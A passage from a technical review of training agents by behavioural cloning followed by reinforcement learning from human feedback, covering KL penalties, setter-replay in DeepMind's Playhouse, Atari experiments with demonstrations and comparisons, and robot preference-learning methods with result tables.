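where $c_t$ is the same probability ratio with its own cap. The value loss is the squared difference between $V(x_t)$ and $v_t$. Espeholt and colleagues show that the two caps have separate effects. Lowering the cap on $\rho_t$ makes $V$ predict the rewards of a policy closer to the actor's, while the cap on $c_t$ changes only how fast the predictions converge.

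While RL pursues reward, the BC loss goes on training the agent to predict what people did. The matching task from MIA's training continues too. With $D$ as the network's estimated probability that an image and a piece of language belong together, the loss for one true pair and one mismatched pair is

$$-\ln D(\text{true pair})-\ln\big(1-D(\text{mismatched pair})\big)$$

For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.105+0.223=0.33$. This loss reuses the human recordings and slowed MIA's training by less than 1%.

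The BC weight is twice the RL weight for movement but 50 times the RL weight for language. The losses differ in scale, so these ratios do not directly measure influence, but they suggest that the agent's speech stayed closer to imitation than its movement did. This may be one reason RL improved instruction-following more than question-answering.

The last term penalises divergence from the cloned policy. The paper reports that, in practice, only the decision whether to speak at each step needed this penalty. A plausible explanation is that speech is rare. A five-minute episode has about 1,125 steps and four instructions, so an agent with a 0.3% chance of speaking at each step would speak about three times. If that chance rose to 3%, it would speak about 34 times.

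### Practising with a recorded instructor

The agent needs someone to give it instructions while it practises. The team judged that most RL algorithms were too unstable and needed too much data for training in live sessions with people. Training only on recorded interactions between people and agents would have required a vast number of recordings.

The team mainly used a method it calls setter-replay, which recreates a recorded episode and replays the setter's actions. The agent acts freely in the solver's place, and the reward model scores its actions. The agent can therefore make many different attempts at the same instruction from one recording.

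A replayed setter cannot react to the agent, however. If the agent asks a clarifying question, it may earn a reward but will get no answer. The original setter also timed each instruction by watching the original solver, so a slower agent may receive the next instruction before it has finished the last one. Finally, the agent can practice only on recorded instructions.

To get around these limits, the team trained agents to play the setter. These setters had the same architecture as the solver and learned by behavioural cloning from people giving instructions and asking questions. The team then froze the setters' weights and had new solvers practise with them. To be useful, a setter has to give instructions that are coherent, possible in the current house and varied enough for the solver to learn from, which is hard for a cloned agent.

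In live sessions with people, solvers trained this way did as well as those trained with setter-replay. They did significantly worse on a fixed set of scenarios in which people had tried to challenge the agent, but equally well on an easier set. Cloned setters may rarely produce the difficult requests that people think of when looking for weaknesses.

### What a KL penalty does to a policy

The house agent needed a KL penalty for only one decision, but the penalty can also cover everything the agent does. The objective is then

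$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $x$ is a whole trajectory or answer, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(x)=\beta\ln[\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)]+\beta\ln Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

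$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose the starting policy chooses a behaviour 10% of the time, and the behaviour's reward is 1 higher than every alternative's. At $\beta=0.5$, the exponential multiplies its weight by $e^2=7.39$, so its new probability is $0.739/(0.739+0.9)$, or 45%. At $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the new probability is over 99.9%.

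The penalty is why the first policy stops at 45%. If the alternatives have a reward of 0, always choosing the better behaviour would give a reward of 1, but the KL divergence from the imitation policy would be $\ln 10=2.30$ nats. At $\beta=0.5$ the objective would be $1-1.15=-0.15$, lower than the 0.10 for not changing at all. At 45% it is 0.25.

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. The scale of a reward model is arbitrary, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward. The arbitrary offset between prompts doesn't affect the best policy, because a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels out in the division by $Z$.

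*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty corresponds to a small update, though in practice using a penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early at the same KL distance. Because this kind of update only reweights behaviours the prior allows, a behaviour with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

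A continuing BC loss and a KL penalty preserve different things. Suppose people turn left and right equally often, and the cloned policy does too. If RL then makes the policy turn left 99% of the time, the KL penalty is 0.64 nats. It cannot exceed 0.69 nats, even if the agent never turns right. The BC loss rises by 1.61 nats, and it would grow without limit as the probability of turning right approached zero.

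A KL penalty does more than BC to discourage new behaviour. Suppose RL raises the probability of an action that people never took from 0.01% to 10%. The KL penalty is 0.60 nats because the starting policy almost never chose that action. The BC loss rises by only 0.11, since human actions still have 90% of the probability. BC does more to preserve the range of human behaviour, but it applies only in situations that people recorded, while a KL penalty can apply wherever the agent goes.

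### Permanent demonstrations in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues trained their Atari agents with a form of deep Q-learning. In this method, a network $Q(o,a)$ predicts the discounted reward that will follow action $a$ after observation $o$, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, adapted the algorithm to start from recorded play.

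Demonstrations show what happens after the expert's action and nothing about the others. Q-learning estimates the value of a situation from the best action available in it, so if an untried action happens to have a high value, the error spreads to every situation that leads there. The margin loss prevents this:

$$J_E=\max_a\big[Q(o,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(o,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action. The margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action, and in the Atari experiments with human feedback it is 1 for every other action. If the expert's action has a value of 2.0 and two alternatives have values of 1.5 and 0.4, the loss is $\max(2.0,\,2.5,\,1.4)-2.0=0.5$. The loss is zero when the value of every alternative is at least 1 below that of the expert's action. Ordinary Q-learning losses also apply to the demonstrations, because the margin loss alone would not keep the values consistent from one step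 to the next.

The full training procedure has four stages:

1. Train the policy on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The untrained reward model outputs small random numbers at this point, so the Q-learning loss only adds some noise.
2. Record the policy's play, collect 500 comparisons of clips and train the reward model on them.
3. Train the policy on the demonstrations for another 60,000 batches, now with meaningful rewards.
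4. Let the agent play for 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, collect more comparisons, update the reward model and repeat, 500 times in all.

The agent learns from a memory that holds its latest million steps. The demonstrations stay in this memory permanently, and the margin loss applies whenever the algorithm samples them. The current reward model computes the rewards for each batch instead of storing them in the memory, so old trajectories never have outdated rewards.

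Keeping the demonstrations permanently has a drawback once the agent plays better than the demonstrator. In *Enduro*, where the expert played rather poorly, the demonstrations worked against the feedback. The Atari agent's discount of 0.99 gives it almost the same horizon in real time as the Playhouse agent's 0.96. Atari agents act about 15 times a second, so a reward loses half its value after 69 steps, or 4.6 seconds.

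### Fresh samples for language models

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) applies the KL-regularised objective directly to text, with the original language model as $\pi_0$. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues all used. PPO samples new answers from the current policy, scores them and updates the policy. It limits how much each round can change the probability of what it sampled.

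That limit already works as a step-by-step KL restraint, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out. But it applies to the distance from the previous policy, and a hundred small moves can add up to a large one. The explicit penalty is for distance from the starting model. For a sampled answer $y$, the quantity to maximise is

$$r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

If an answer is now 100 times as likely as under the starting model, a penalty with $\beta=0.1$ lowers its score by 0.46. The logarithm of the probability ratio is a sum over tokens, so the algorithm can also apply the penalty to each token separately.

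### Turning the reward into an instruction for robots

PPO needs new samples from the current policy for every round. This is practical with text, but Torne and colleagues consider PPO too sample-inefficient for real robots. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also need the probability of the actions the policy generates. That probability is hard to compute for the many robot policies that use flow matching, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions.

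Freeform Preference Learning avoids the problem by putting the reward model's scores for each recorded attempt in the policy's prompt. The policy then learns by imitation:

$$L=-\sum_t\ln\pi_\theta\big(a_t\mid s_t,\,l_1,r(\tau\mid l_1),\dots,l_K,r(\tau\mid l_K)\big)$$

A prompt for the toast task might give a speed of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1, in standard deviations from the average attempt. An unhygienic attempt is a good demonstration of how to act when the prompt contains a low hygiene score, so every recording can be used for training. At run time, the operator puts high scores in the prompt. The researchers can then record the new policy, collect more preferences and train again. They collected between 128 and 400 robot attempts per task.

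Since the training is still imitation, it has no term that pushes the policy away from recorded behaviour. The risk instead comes from the prompt, because an operator has to choose suitable target scores, and scores well above any in the data require behaviour the policy was never trained to produce.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reduces the input to a single positive or negative label. Its method, RECAP, trains robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. People mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct the robot. Each step before the end gets a reward of −1 and a failure gets a large extra penalty, so in a successful attempt the value of a situation is minus the number of steps left.

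A value network learns to predict this number from the robot's cameras and instructions. The advantage of an action is the reward over the next $N$ steps plus the predicted value afterwards, minus the predicted value before. If the network first predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later predicts 30, the advantage is $-50-30+100=20$, so the robot has saved 20 steps.

RECAP adds the label "Advantage: positive" to the policy's text input for actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. It always labels human corrections as positive because it assumes that experts correct well. The policy trains on all the data with these labels included, and at run time it receives the positive label.

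This procedure is closely related to the KL-regularised solution. By Bayes' rule, giving the policy the positive label multiplies each action's probability by how often that action was labelled positive, then rescales. Suppose an action makes up 10% of the data in some situation and is labelled positive 80% of the time, while the alternatives are labelled positive 20% of the time. The label raises the action's probability to $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or 31%. The operator can strengthen the effect by applying the same factor more than once. Applying it twice gives 64%.

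Amin and colleagues chose this over weighted regression, a form of imitation that gives better actions more weight, because weighted regression largely ignores poor data. To guard against drift, they also start each new round from the pre-trained policy and train it on everything collected so far, including the demonstrations, so errors in one round's weights do not carry over to the next.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) also uses only supervised learning, to train one policy shared by fleets of up to 96 robots. People only reset the scene and label attempts as successes or failures. The method takes up to three seconds from just before a failure, finds about ten successful attempts that went through similar moments, and trains more often on those parts of the successful attempts. It never imitates actions from failed attempts.

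### Cloning with later improvement in mind

All these methods depend on the cloned policy sometimes trying something better. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy trained with ordinary BC can fail to do this. The paper's theory covers tasks with a limited set of situations and actions, in which BC copies the observed frequencies and so gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator happened not to use in the recordings. The paper constructs tasks in which, with too few demonstrations, this rules out near-optimal behaviour at least half the time. However long the cloned policy practises, it never tries the missing action.

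Random noise in every situation would bring the action back, but it would also spoil behaviour that the demonstrations had already settled. Posterior behavioural cloning adds variety only where the data leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. If $n(s)$ is the number of demonstrations of situation $s$, $n(s,a)$ the number that used action $a$, and $A$ the number of possible actions, the two estimates are

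$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)},\qquad \pi_{\mathrm{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

With four demonstrations and five possible actions, an action that never appeared has a probability of 0 under BC and 1/9, or 11%, under the posterior. With 400 demonstrations, the posterior probability falls to 0.25%, because the action's absence is good evidence that the demonstrator avoids it.

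The final policy is mostly the BC policy, mixed with a small share of the posterior. If that share is 10%, the unseen action in the first case has a probability of 1.1%. Under the KL-regularised solution with $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 would raise this probability to 99.6%, whereas with the BC policy alone it would stay at zero.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as BC, up to a constant factor. To try actions that the demonstrator seldom takes, the mixture needs roughly $A+H$ times as many samples as the demonstrator would, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Uniform noise with the same performance guarantee can need a number of samples that grows with the size of the demonstration set.

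Robot movements are continuous, so the researchers can't count actions. Instead, they train several networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions disagree. They then add noise to each demonstrated action in proportion to the disagreement and train the policy on these noisy actions. Only this pre-training step changes, so a team can follow it with policy gradients, best-of-n or other fine-tuning. A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but if the probability is tiny, a robot may never try the action in the few hundred attempts a team can run.

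## How much does it improve on imitation in games and simulated worlds?

DeepMind's house agent gives the most direct measurement of how much the method improves on imitation, because the researchers could test the same network with and without reinforcement learning, and people made all the judgements. Most other results for games rely on a simulated rater, a program that reads the true score or applies a fixed rule to decide which attempt is better.

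### The house agent

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes six scripted tests in the Playhouse: going somewhere, lifting an object, putting one object next to another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. A program generates each instruction and checks the outcome. As with MIA, the team did not train the main agents on these tests.

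On the test with instructions of the form "put X next to Y", the cloned agent improved for about 700,000 updates and then levelled off. More behavioural cloning made no difference, but adding RL roughly doubled the success rate, so longer training alone does not explain the RL agent's improvement.

A larger cloned agent did not close the gap either. The RL agent, with 71 million parameters, beat a cloned agent of the same size on all six tests and also improved on one with 165 million parameters. However, the RL agent had learned from 5.1 million human marks that the cloned agents did not use. The experiments therefore show the combined effect of the marks and RL, but not whether spending the same hours of human work on recording more demonstrations would have helped as much.

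The team also trained an agent with RL on the rewards from the scripted tests. It did well on those tests but poorly on requests from people, presumably because the requests were too varied for it. RL was therefore not enough without a reward that covered the sorts of things people ask for.

The team picked 162 test scenarios at random from sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent. One person asked for two objects that swim in water, and another told the agent to touch a potted plant with a toy bird. Each agent continued every scenario ten times, for a total of 1,620 attempts per agent, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded. The RL agent did significantly better than the cloned agent of the same size. It also beat the larger cloned agent and took less time on the tasks it completed.

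The team considered live sessions the most important test. In each five-minute session, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions or questions and judged whether it succeeded. The RL agent succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% of the time. It calls the gain over the cloned agent significant but does not state the cloned agent's rate. In 2021, an earlier cloned agent, MIA, succeeded in over 70% of its live interactions. If the newer cloned agent had the same rate, RL added up to 19 percentage points, but the tests were separate and the requests may have differed in difficulty.

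RL improved movement much more than speech, and in the live sessions it saved the most time on instructions. An overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of requests. The team's prompts for collecting sessions between people and agents covered 15 kinds of instruction and 10 kinds of question.

The researchers also varied the size of the network, from 5 million parameters to 18, 71 and 165 million, scaling the cloned policy, the reward model and the RL agent together. RL beat cloning at every size, and the RL agent kept improving up to the largest. The results suggest that the method had not reached its limit. Because all three grew together, though, the results cannot show whether a larger policy or a more accurate reward model caused the improvement.

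### Two rounds of tower-building

These results come from applying the method once. To test whether repeating it would help, the team focused on requests to build a tower, in which people could specify the objects and the location.

In the first round, the cloned agent played 55,000 episodes, raters marked them, and the team trained a reward model and then an RL agent. In the second round, people gave this RL agent tower-building instructions in another 66,000 episodes, and the team trained a second reward model on the marks from both rounds. The second reward model and the second agent both started again from the cloned weights, so the second agent benefited from the first only through the new recordings and marks.

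DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the success rates:

| Who built the tower | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 28% |
| RL agent, round 1 | 57% |
| RL agent, round 2 | 72% |
| People | 61% |

The first round eliminated 40% of the cloned agent's failures, and the second eliminated 35% of those that remained. After the second round, the agent was more reliable than the average person in the same role, even though its training started from an imitation policy that did less than half as well as people.

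In the second round, the reward model had more than twice as many episodes to learn from, and the new ones showed a better agent, whose remaining mistakes may have been rare in the first set. Collecting all 121,000 episodes from the cloned agent would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of newer data.

The method can also take a lot of human time. If the tower episodes lasted the usual five minutes, they add up to about 10,000 hours of play for one type of request. DeepMind collected more than 25 years of interaction between agents and hundreds of people across the whole project.

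### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tested the method on more tasks with far less feedback. They compared four ways to train an agent:

- imitation alone;
- comparisons of clips, without demonstrations;
- demonstrations followed by comparisons;
- the same combination, plus automatic labels that prefer the demonstrator's clips to the early agent's.

The researchers ran every approach except imitation alone with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels and measured scores after 50 million steps of play. In most experiments a simulated rater supplied the labels. A person giving 750 labels an hour would need about nine hours to supply 6,800 and an hour and a half to supply 1,133.

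The method beat imitation in seven of the nine games, according to the paper's abstract. According to the results section, demonstrations and comparisons together beat imitation in eight, all except *Private Eye*. The count probably depends on the number of labels, because the discussion links the figure of seven to about 1,000 comparisons. In six games, the method beat imitation on every schedule.

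Imitation alone does badly in most Atari games, so an agent can beat it without playing well. The demonstrator, an expert game tester, is harder to beat. The table gives the demonstrator's average score and the scores of two agents that started from the same demonstrations. One learned from 6,800 simulated comparisons plus automatic labels, and the other learned from the game's true score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Agent trained on comparisons | Agent trained on true score |
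|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

In *Pong* and *Enduro*, the agent did better than even a perfect copy of the demonstrator could have. The demonstrator lost at *Pong* by eight points on average and never finished ahead, while the agent won by 19. In *Enduro*, the agent's average score was well above the demonstrator's best score of 803.

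The researchers count the agent as superhuman in only these two games. The *Breakout* agent also averaged more than the demonstrator's best score of 79, but its results varied widely between runs, depending on whether it discovered that it could send the ball through a gap to bounce behind the wall of bricks, which the demonstrator never did. The demonstrator scored higher than the agent in the other six games, usually by a wide margin.

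Training on comparisons produced a higher score than training on the true score in *Pong* and *Private Eye*. In *Beamrider*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Q\*bert* and *Enduro*, it scored 62% to 79% as high. These are good results for so little feedback. The true score rewards the agent throughout its play, whereas 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.7%.

*Seaquest* was the worst case, with a score 4% of that reached by training on the true score. The player commands a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface. The researchers had replaced the boundaries between games with a small penalty, which the agent could more than recover by spending the extra time shooting. The comparisons also didn't show how much more bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies.

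### When demonstrations are essential, and when they get in the way

In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to climb ladders, jump gaps and avoid a skull before scoring, so an agent that moves at random almost never earns a point. If one clip in 1,000 contained a reward, 500 pairs of clips would yield about one informative comparison, and the rest would be ties. The reward model would learn almost nothing, so the agent would not improve and the next clips would be just as uninformative. This is why comparisons alone produced no progress. A policy that copies an expert reaches some of the rewards, so the rater sees some clips that are better than others.

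Even with demonstrations, the agent reached only 9% of the expert's score. Training on the true score raised that to 14%, so most of the shortfall must come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward model.

Demonstrations also saved effort in other games. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with demonstrations and the shortest label schedule beat one with no demonstrations and six times as many labels. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Using just a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using the full set.

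*Enduro* is the exception. An agent trained on 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations scored 1,600 there, compared with 1,200 for the agent in the table. Gradually phasing out the imitation loss during training raised scores in *Enduro* but lowered them in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. How long to keep imitating depends on how well the demonstrator plays compared with what the agent can learn on its own.

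*Private Eye* went badly for a different reason. The expert's five demonstrations lasted about two and a half minutes each and all scored between 70,375 and 74,456. Such consistent play is easy to copy, and previous work had struggled to beat imitation in this game even with access to the true score. Further training could therefore add little, and training on comparisons without automatic labels made the agent much worse. A plausible explanation is that, because most comparisons in this game are ties, the agent abandoned a good copied route to pursue what was mostly noise in the reward model. The 1,000 automatic labels prevented the worst of the decline because they in effect rewarded the agent for resembling the expert.

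Ibarz and colleagues also repeated the combined method with labels from human contractors, on the two longest schedules. In most games these labels worked about as well as simulated ones. They worked better only in *Beamrider*, and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, combining demonstrations and comparisons made progress with simulated labels but failed with human ones. The contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The game was also unusually sensitive to labelling mistakes.

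The reward model kept receiving new labels while the agent learned, and agents trained on a frozen reward model did much worse in three games. The RL algorithm also affected the scores. Without demonstrations, the Q-learning agent scored 3,000 in *Beamrider* and 1,600 in *Enduro*, while the policy-gradient agent of Christiano and colleagues, with 5,500 labels, scored 10,000 in *Beamrider* and 0 in *Enduro*. Differences this large make it unsafe to compare the method's results across papers that use different algorithms.

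### A modern console game

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied the method to *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox team combat game with more complex graphics and controls than Atari games. The agent sees the same picture as a player and controls 12 buttons and two joysticks. The researchers trained a transformer with 103 million parameters to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play.

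The test covers about the first ten seconds of a match. A player starts at one of four points on a small island and runs to one of three jump pads, which launch players to different parts of the main map. The researchers wanted the agent to choose one particular pad every time, but people use all three, so an agent that imitates them well will too.

An agent acting at random never reached a pad. The imitation agent reached one in 56% of 1,000 attempts. Training it further to imitate 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89%, with the attempts spread fairly evenly over the three pads. An agent trained on those 300 runs alone reached a pad about 80% of the time. When it missed, it always ran into the wall behind the pad, whereas the agent with the broader training sometimes turned round and tried again.

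A simulated rater then ranked 1,000 of the agent's attempts. It placed attempts that reached the chosen pad first, then those that reached another pad, then those that reached none, and ranked faster attempts higher within each group. A ranking of 1,000 attempts provides 499,500 pairwise comparisons, but about 100 were enough for the reward model to predict more than 90% of the preferences on new attempts. This reward model used the imitation agent's internal representation of the game. Reward models that used a random projection of the images did worse at every dataset size.

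Finally, the agent practised for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, and received one reward at the end of each. The researchers updated only the network's output layers and did not need a KL penalty. When the target was the left pad, the agent went there about a third of the time before this training and consistently afterwards.

The right pad should have been just as easy, but without further help the agent reached it only about 40% of the time. Imitation had left a gap in its behaviour, as only 1% of the attempts that reached the right pad had begun at the two starting points on the right-hand side. The agent therefore hardly ever did anything that RL could reinforce in half its practice episodes. The original imitation agent, before training on the 300 runs, had more varied behaviour. With RL, it learned to reach the two pads more evenly, but more slowly and with lower final success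 rates.

Jelley and colleagues solved the problem by adding another round of imitation before RL. They used the reward model to pick the best 20% of the agent's own attempts and trained the agent to copy them. The agent was still unreliable, but it now succeeded often enough to give RL successes to learn from. RL then raised the success rate to nearly 100% for either pad.

This experiment shows that the whole procedure can work from raw images in a commercial game. It is a weaker test of learning from human judgement, because a program supplied every label without error by checking which pad the agent had reached.

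### Small controlled tests and recent game agents

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested an algorithm called BRIDGE, which first clones demonstrations and then learns from preference comparisons, trying only policies that stay close to the cloned one. They measured regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over the course of learning. BRIDGE had lower regret than either cloning or comparisons alone on two small tasks with a finite set of situations and on two simulated robots. The preferences were simulated, and each experiment had 20 runs.

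They also proved a bound on the regret after $T$ comparisons when the agent starts with $n$ demonstrations. Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, it is

$$R_T\lesssim\sqrt{T\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest step that the demonstrator ever takes. With 1,000 comparisons, going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 makes the first term five times smaller and the second ten times smaller. This happens because more demonstrations narrow down where the best policy can be, so the agent wastes fewer comparisons on poor ones. However, the proof assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy. It explains how demonstrations save comparisons, but not how an agent can overtake the person it copied, as in *Pong*.

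Learning from demonstrations and comparisons at the same time may also work better. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, trained a reward model on both together, treating every good demonstration as better than anything the agent did. On four simulated tasks, including a running robot and a lunar lander, this beat the usual method of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons second. The labels were again simulated.

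The sequence they tested used the demonstrations to train a reward model instead of a policy, so the result is not direct evidence against cloning first. Their method also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the alternatives could not use. No single mixture of data was always best, and good demonstrations alone gave the highest scores on two of the four tasks. Their rule for demonstrations also resembles the automatic labels that did harm in *Breakout*.

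Recent game agents are often still trained by imitation and then RL, but with data or rewards from a different source. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a *Minecraft* agent that learns by behavioural cloning alongside a reward model, then practises entirely inside a learned simulation of the game. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a small model first imitates a larger model's play. Its reward in the RL stage is the change in the game's score, so no one has to judge its behaviour.

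*Pixels to Play* (2025) points out that to use a game's score or result, developers have to build a way to extract it from each game, which typically limits an RL agent to a single game. A reward model that judges the picture on the screen does not need this access, but it does need human raters.

When a score is available, imitation can also come after RL. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained *Super Mario Bros.* agents by RL to win levels and to favour running, killing enemies or collecting items. They then fine-tuned the agents on recordings of people playing. The agents acted more like people afterwards and kept much of their original playing style.

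## Does the gain carry over to robots and language models?

In most of the game experiments, a program stood in for the human rater. With real robots and text, people usually have to do the judging. Robot practice is also slow, because every attempt happens in real time and someone has to reset the objects afterwards. Training on judgements has beaten imitation in both settings, but with robots the size of the gain depends heavily on what researchers ask people to judge.

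### One overall preference or several

Torne and colleagues tested Freeform Preference Learning, in which raters compare attempts on several named axes, against two kinds of imitation. Plain behavioural cloning (BC) used only the original demonstrations, while filtered BC also used the robot's own successful attempts.

They also trained policies on a single overall preference, using the same policy training as for the named axes. One version learned from the same number of pairs of attempts, and the other learned from extra pairs to make up for having only one label per pair. They ran each method 20 times on each task.

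| Task | BC | Filtered BC | One preference, same pairs | One preference, extra pairs | Named axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay a table | 68% | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 15% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 33% | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

A single overall preference added only two or three percentage points to plain BC, less than the standard error of four points on each average. A shortage of labels does not explain this. On the toast task, the researchers increased the number of overall preferences from 295 to 1,492, and the robot went from no successes in 20 attempts to two. For the shorts, a full match would have taken about 2,390 labels. The researchers stopped at 1,336, having already spent more time on labelling than the named axes had required.

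One proposed explanation is that overall preferences are ambiguous when one attempt is unhygienic and the other drops the toast. Success labels also left out information. Policies trained on these labels learned to put the plates in the right places but often dropped them instead of setting them down.

The cube task exaggerates the advantage of named axes. The robot has to put the cube in a specific one of three bowls, and an operator can specify the bowl by asking for a high score on its axis. The cloned policy's 33% matches choosing a bowl at random. Without this task, named axes average 73%, filtered BC 40% and one preference with extra pairs 39%, so named axes still lead by 33 points.

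A single overall preference worked well in one simulated task, where a robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. Policies trained on that preference succeeded 73% to 79% of the time, compared with 4% for BC, 9% for filtered BC and 84% for named axes. The recordings contained few complete successes, so filtered BC had little to copy, whereas a comparison can still rank two failures. The poor results on real robots therefore suggest that overall preferences fail when attempts differ in several ways and raters have no settled way to weigh those differences.

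How the policy uses the scores also matters. In the same simulation, the researchers averaged the scores across all the axes and used the result to weight imitation, so that better attempts counted for more. This policy succeeded only 18% of the time. The test both merged the axes and used the scores as weights instead of as input to the policy, so it cannot show which change lowered the success rate.

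In another simulated task, the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy trained on named axes combined the speed of the fast left-peg demonstrations with the right-peg target and took 253 steps, compared with 348 for the cloned policy and 396 for the one trained on a single preference.

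### Success labels, key presses and takeovers

Other robot teams ask people for simpler judgements. For the π\*0.6 robots, Amin and colleagues combined success labels with corrections by operators. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) had an operator press a key when the robot completed the task. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built PACT, a system that treats an operator's decision to take control as a preference for the operator's action over the robot's.

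| System | Tasks | Human judgement | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π\*0.6 | Folding laundry, making espresso, assembling boxes | Raters label outcomes and operators correct mistakes | The same model fine-tuned on demonstrations | On varied laundry and espresso, more than twice the successes per hour and about half the failures |
| RL-100 | Eight tasks, including pouring, bowling and folding towels | An operator signals success, except in one task scored by a formula | Cloned policy, 68% success | 92% after RL on recorded attempts, 100% after live practice |
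| PACT | Five tasks, from pressing a toaster handle to assembly | An operator takes over when the robot goes wrong | RL with takeovers, 58% success | 82.5% success |

None of the three trains a reward model on comparisons of attempts, so none tests the full method this report covers. They do show how much human judgement can improve a robot that has already learned from demonstrations.

The π\*0.6 baseline was already better than ordinary imitation because its pre-training had included the value network and advantage labels, so the reported gain is only what practice on the robot added. After that practice, the success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

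Corrections were not always necessary. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, with success labels but no corrections, raised throughput (successes per hour) by 50%. Box assembly needed more data, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Its throughput fell after the first round, then rose to double the original level after the second.

The team also tested whether success labels could remove one specific mistake. They laid out a T-shirt in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues consider corrections useful for large errors but less so for subtle qualities such as speed, partly because the robot's movement is disrupted when a person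 takes over.

Lei and colleagues achieved 24 of their 32 percentage points of improvement before live RL began. Their robots first practised with the cloned policy. The researchers then trained on the recordings, collected more attempts with the better policy, and repeated this cycle. Box folding went from 48% to 96%, and live practice then removed the remaining failures.

Each final policy succeeded in at least 50 consecutive test attempts. At 95% confidence, 50 straight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. For towel folding, one version of the policy succeeded 250 times in a row, which lowers that limit to about 1.2%.

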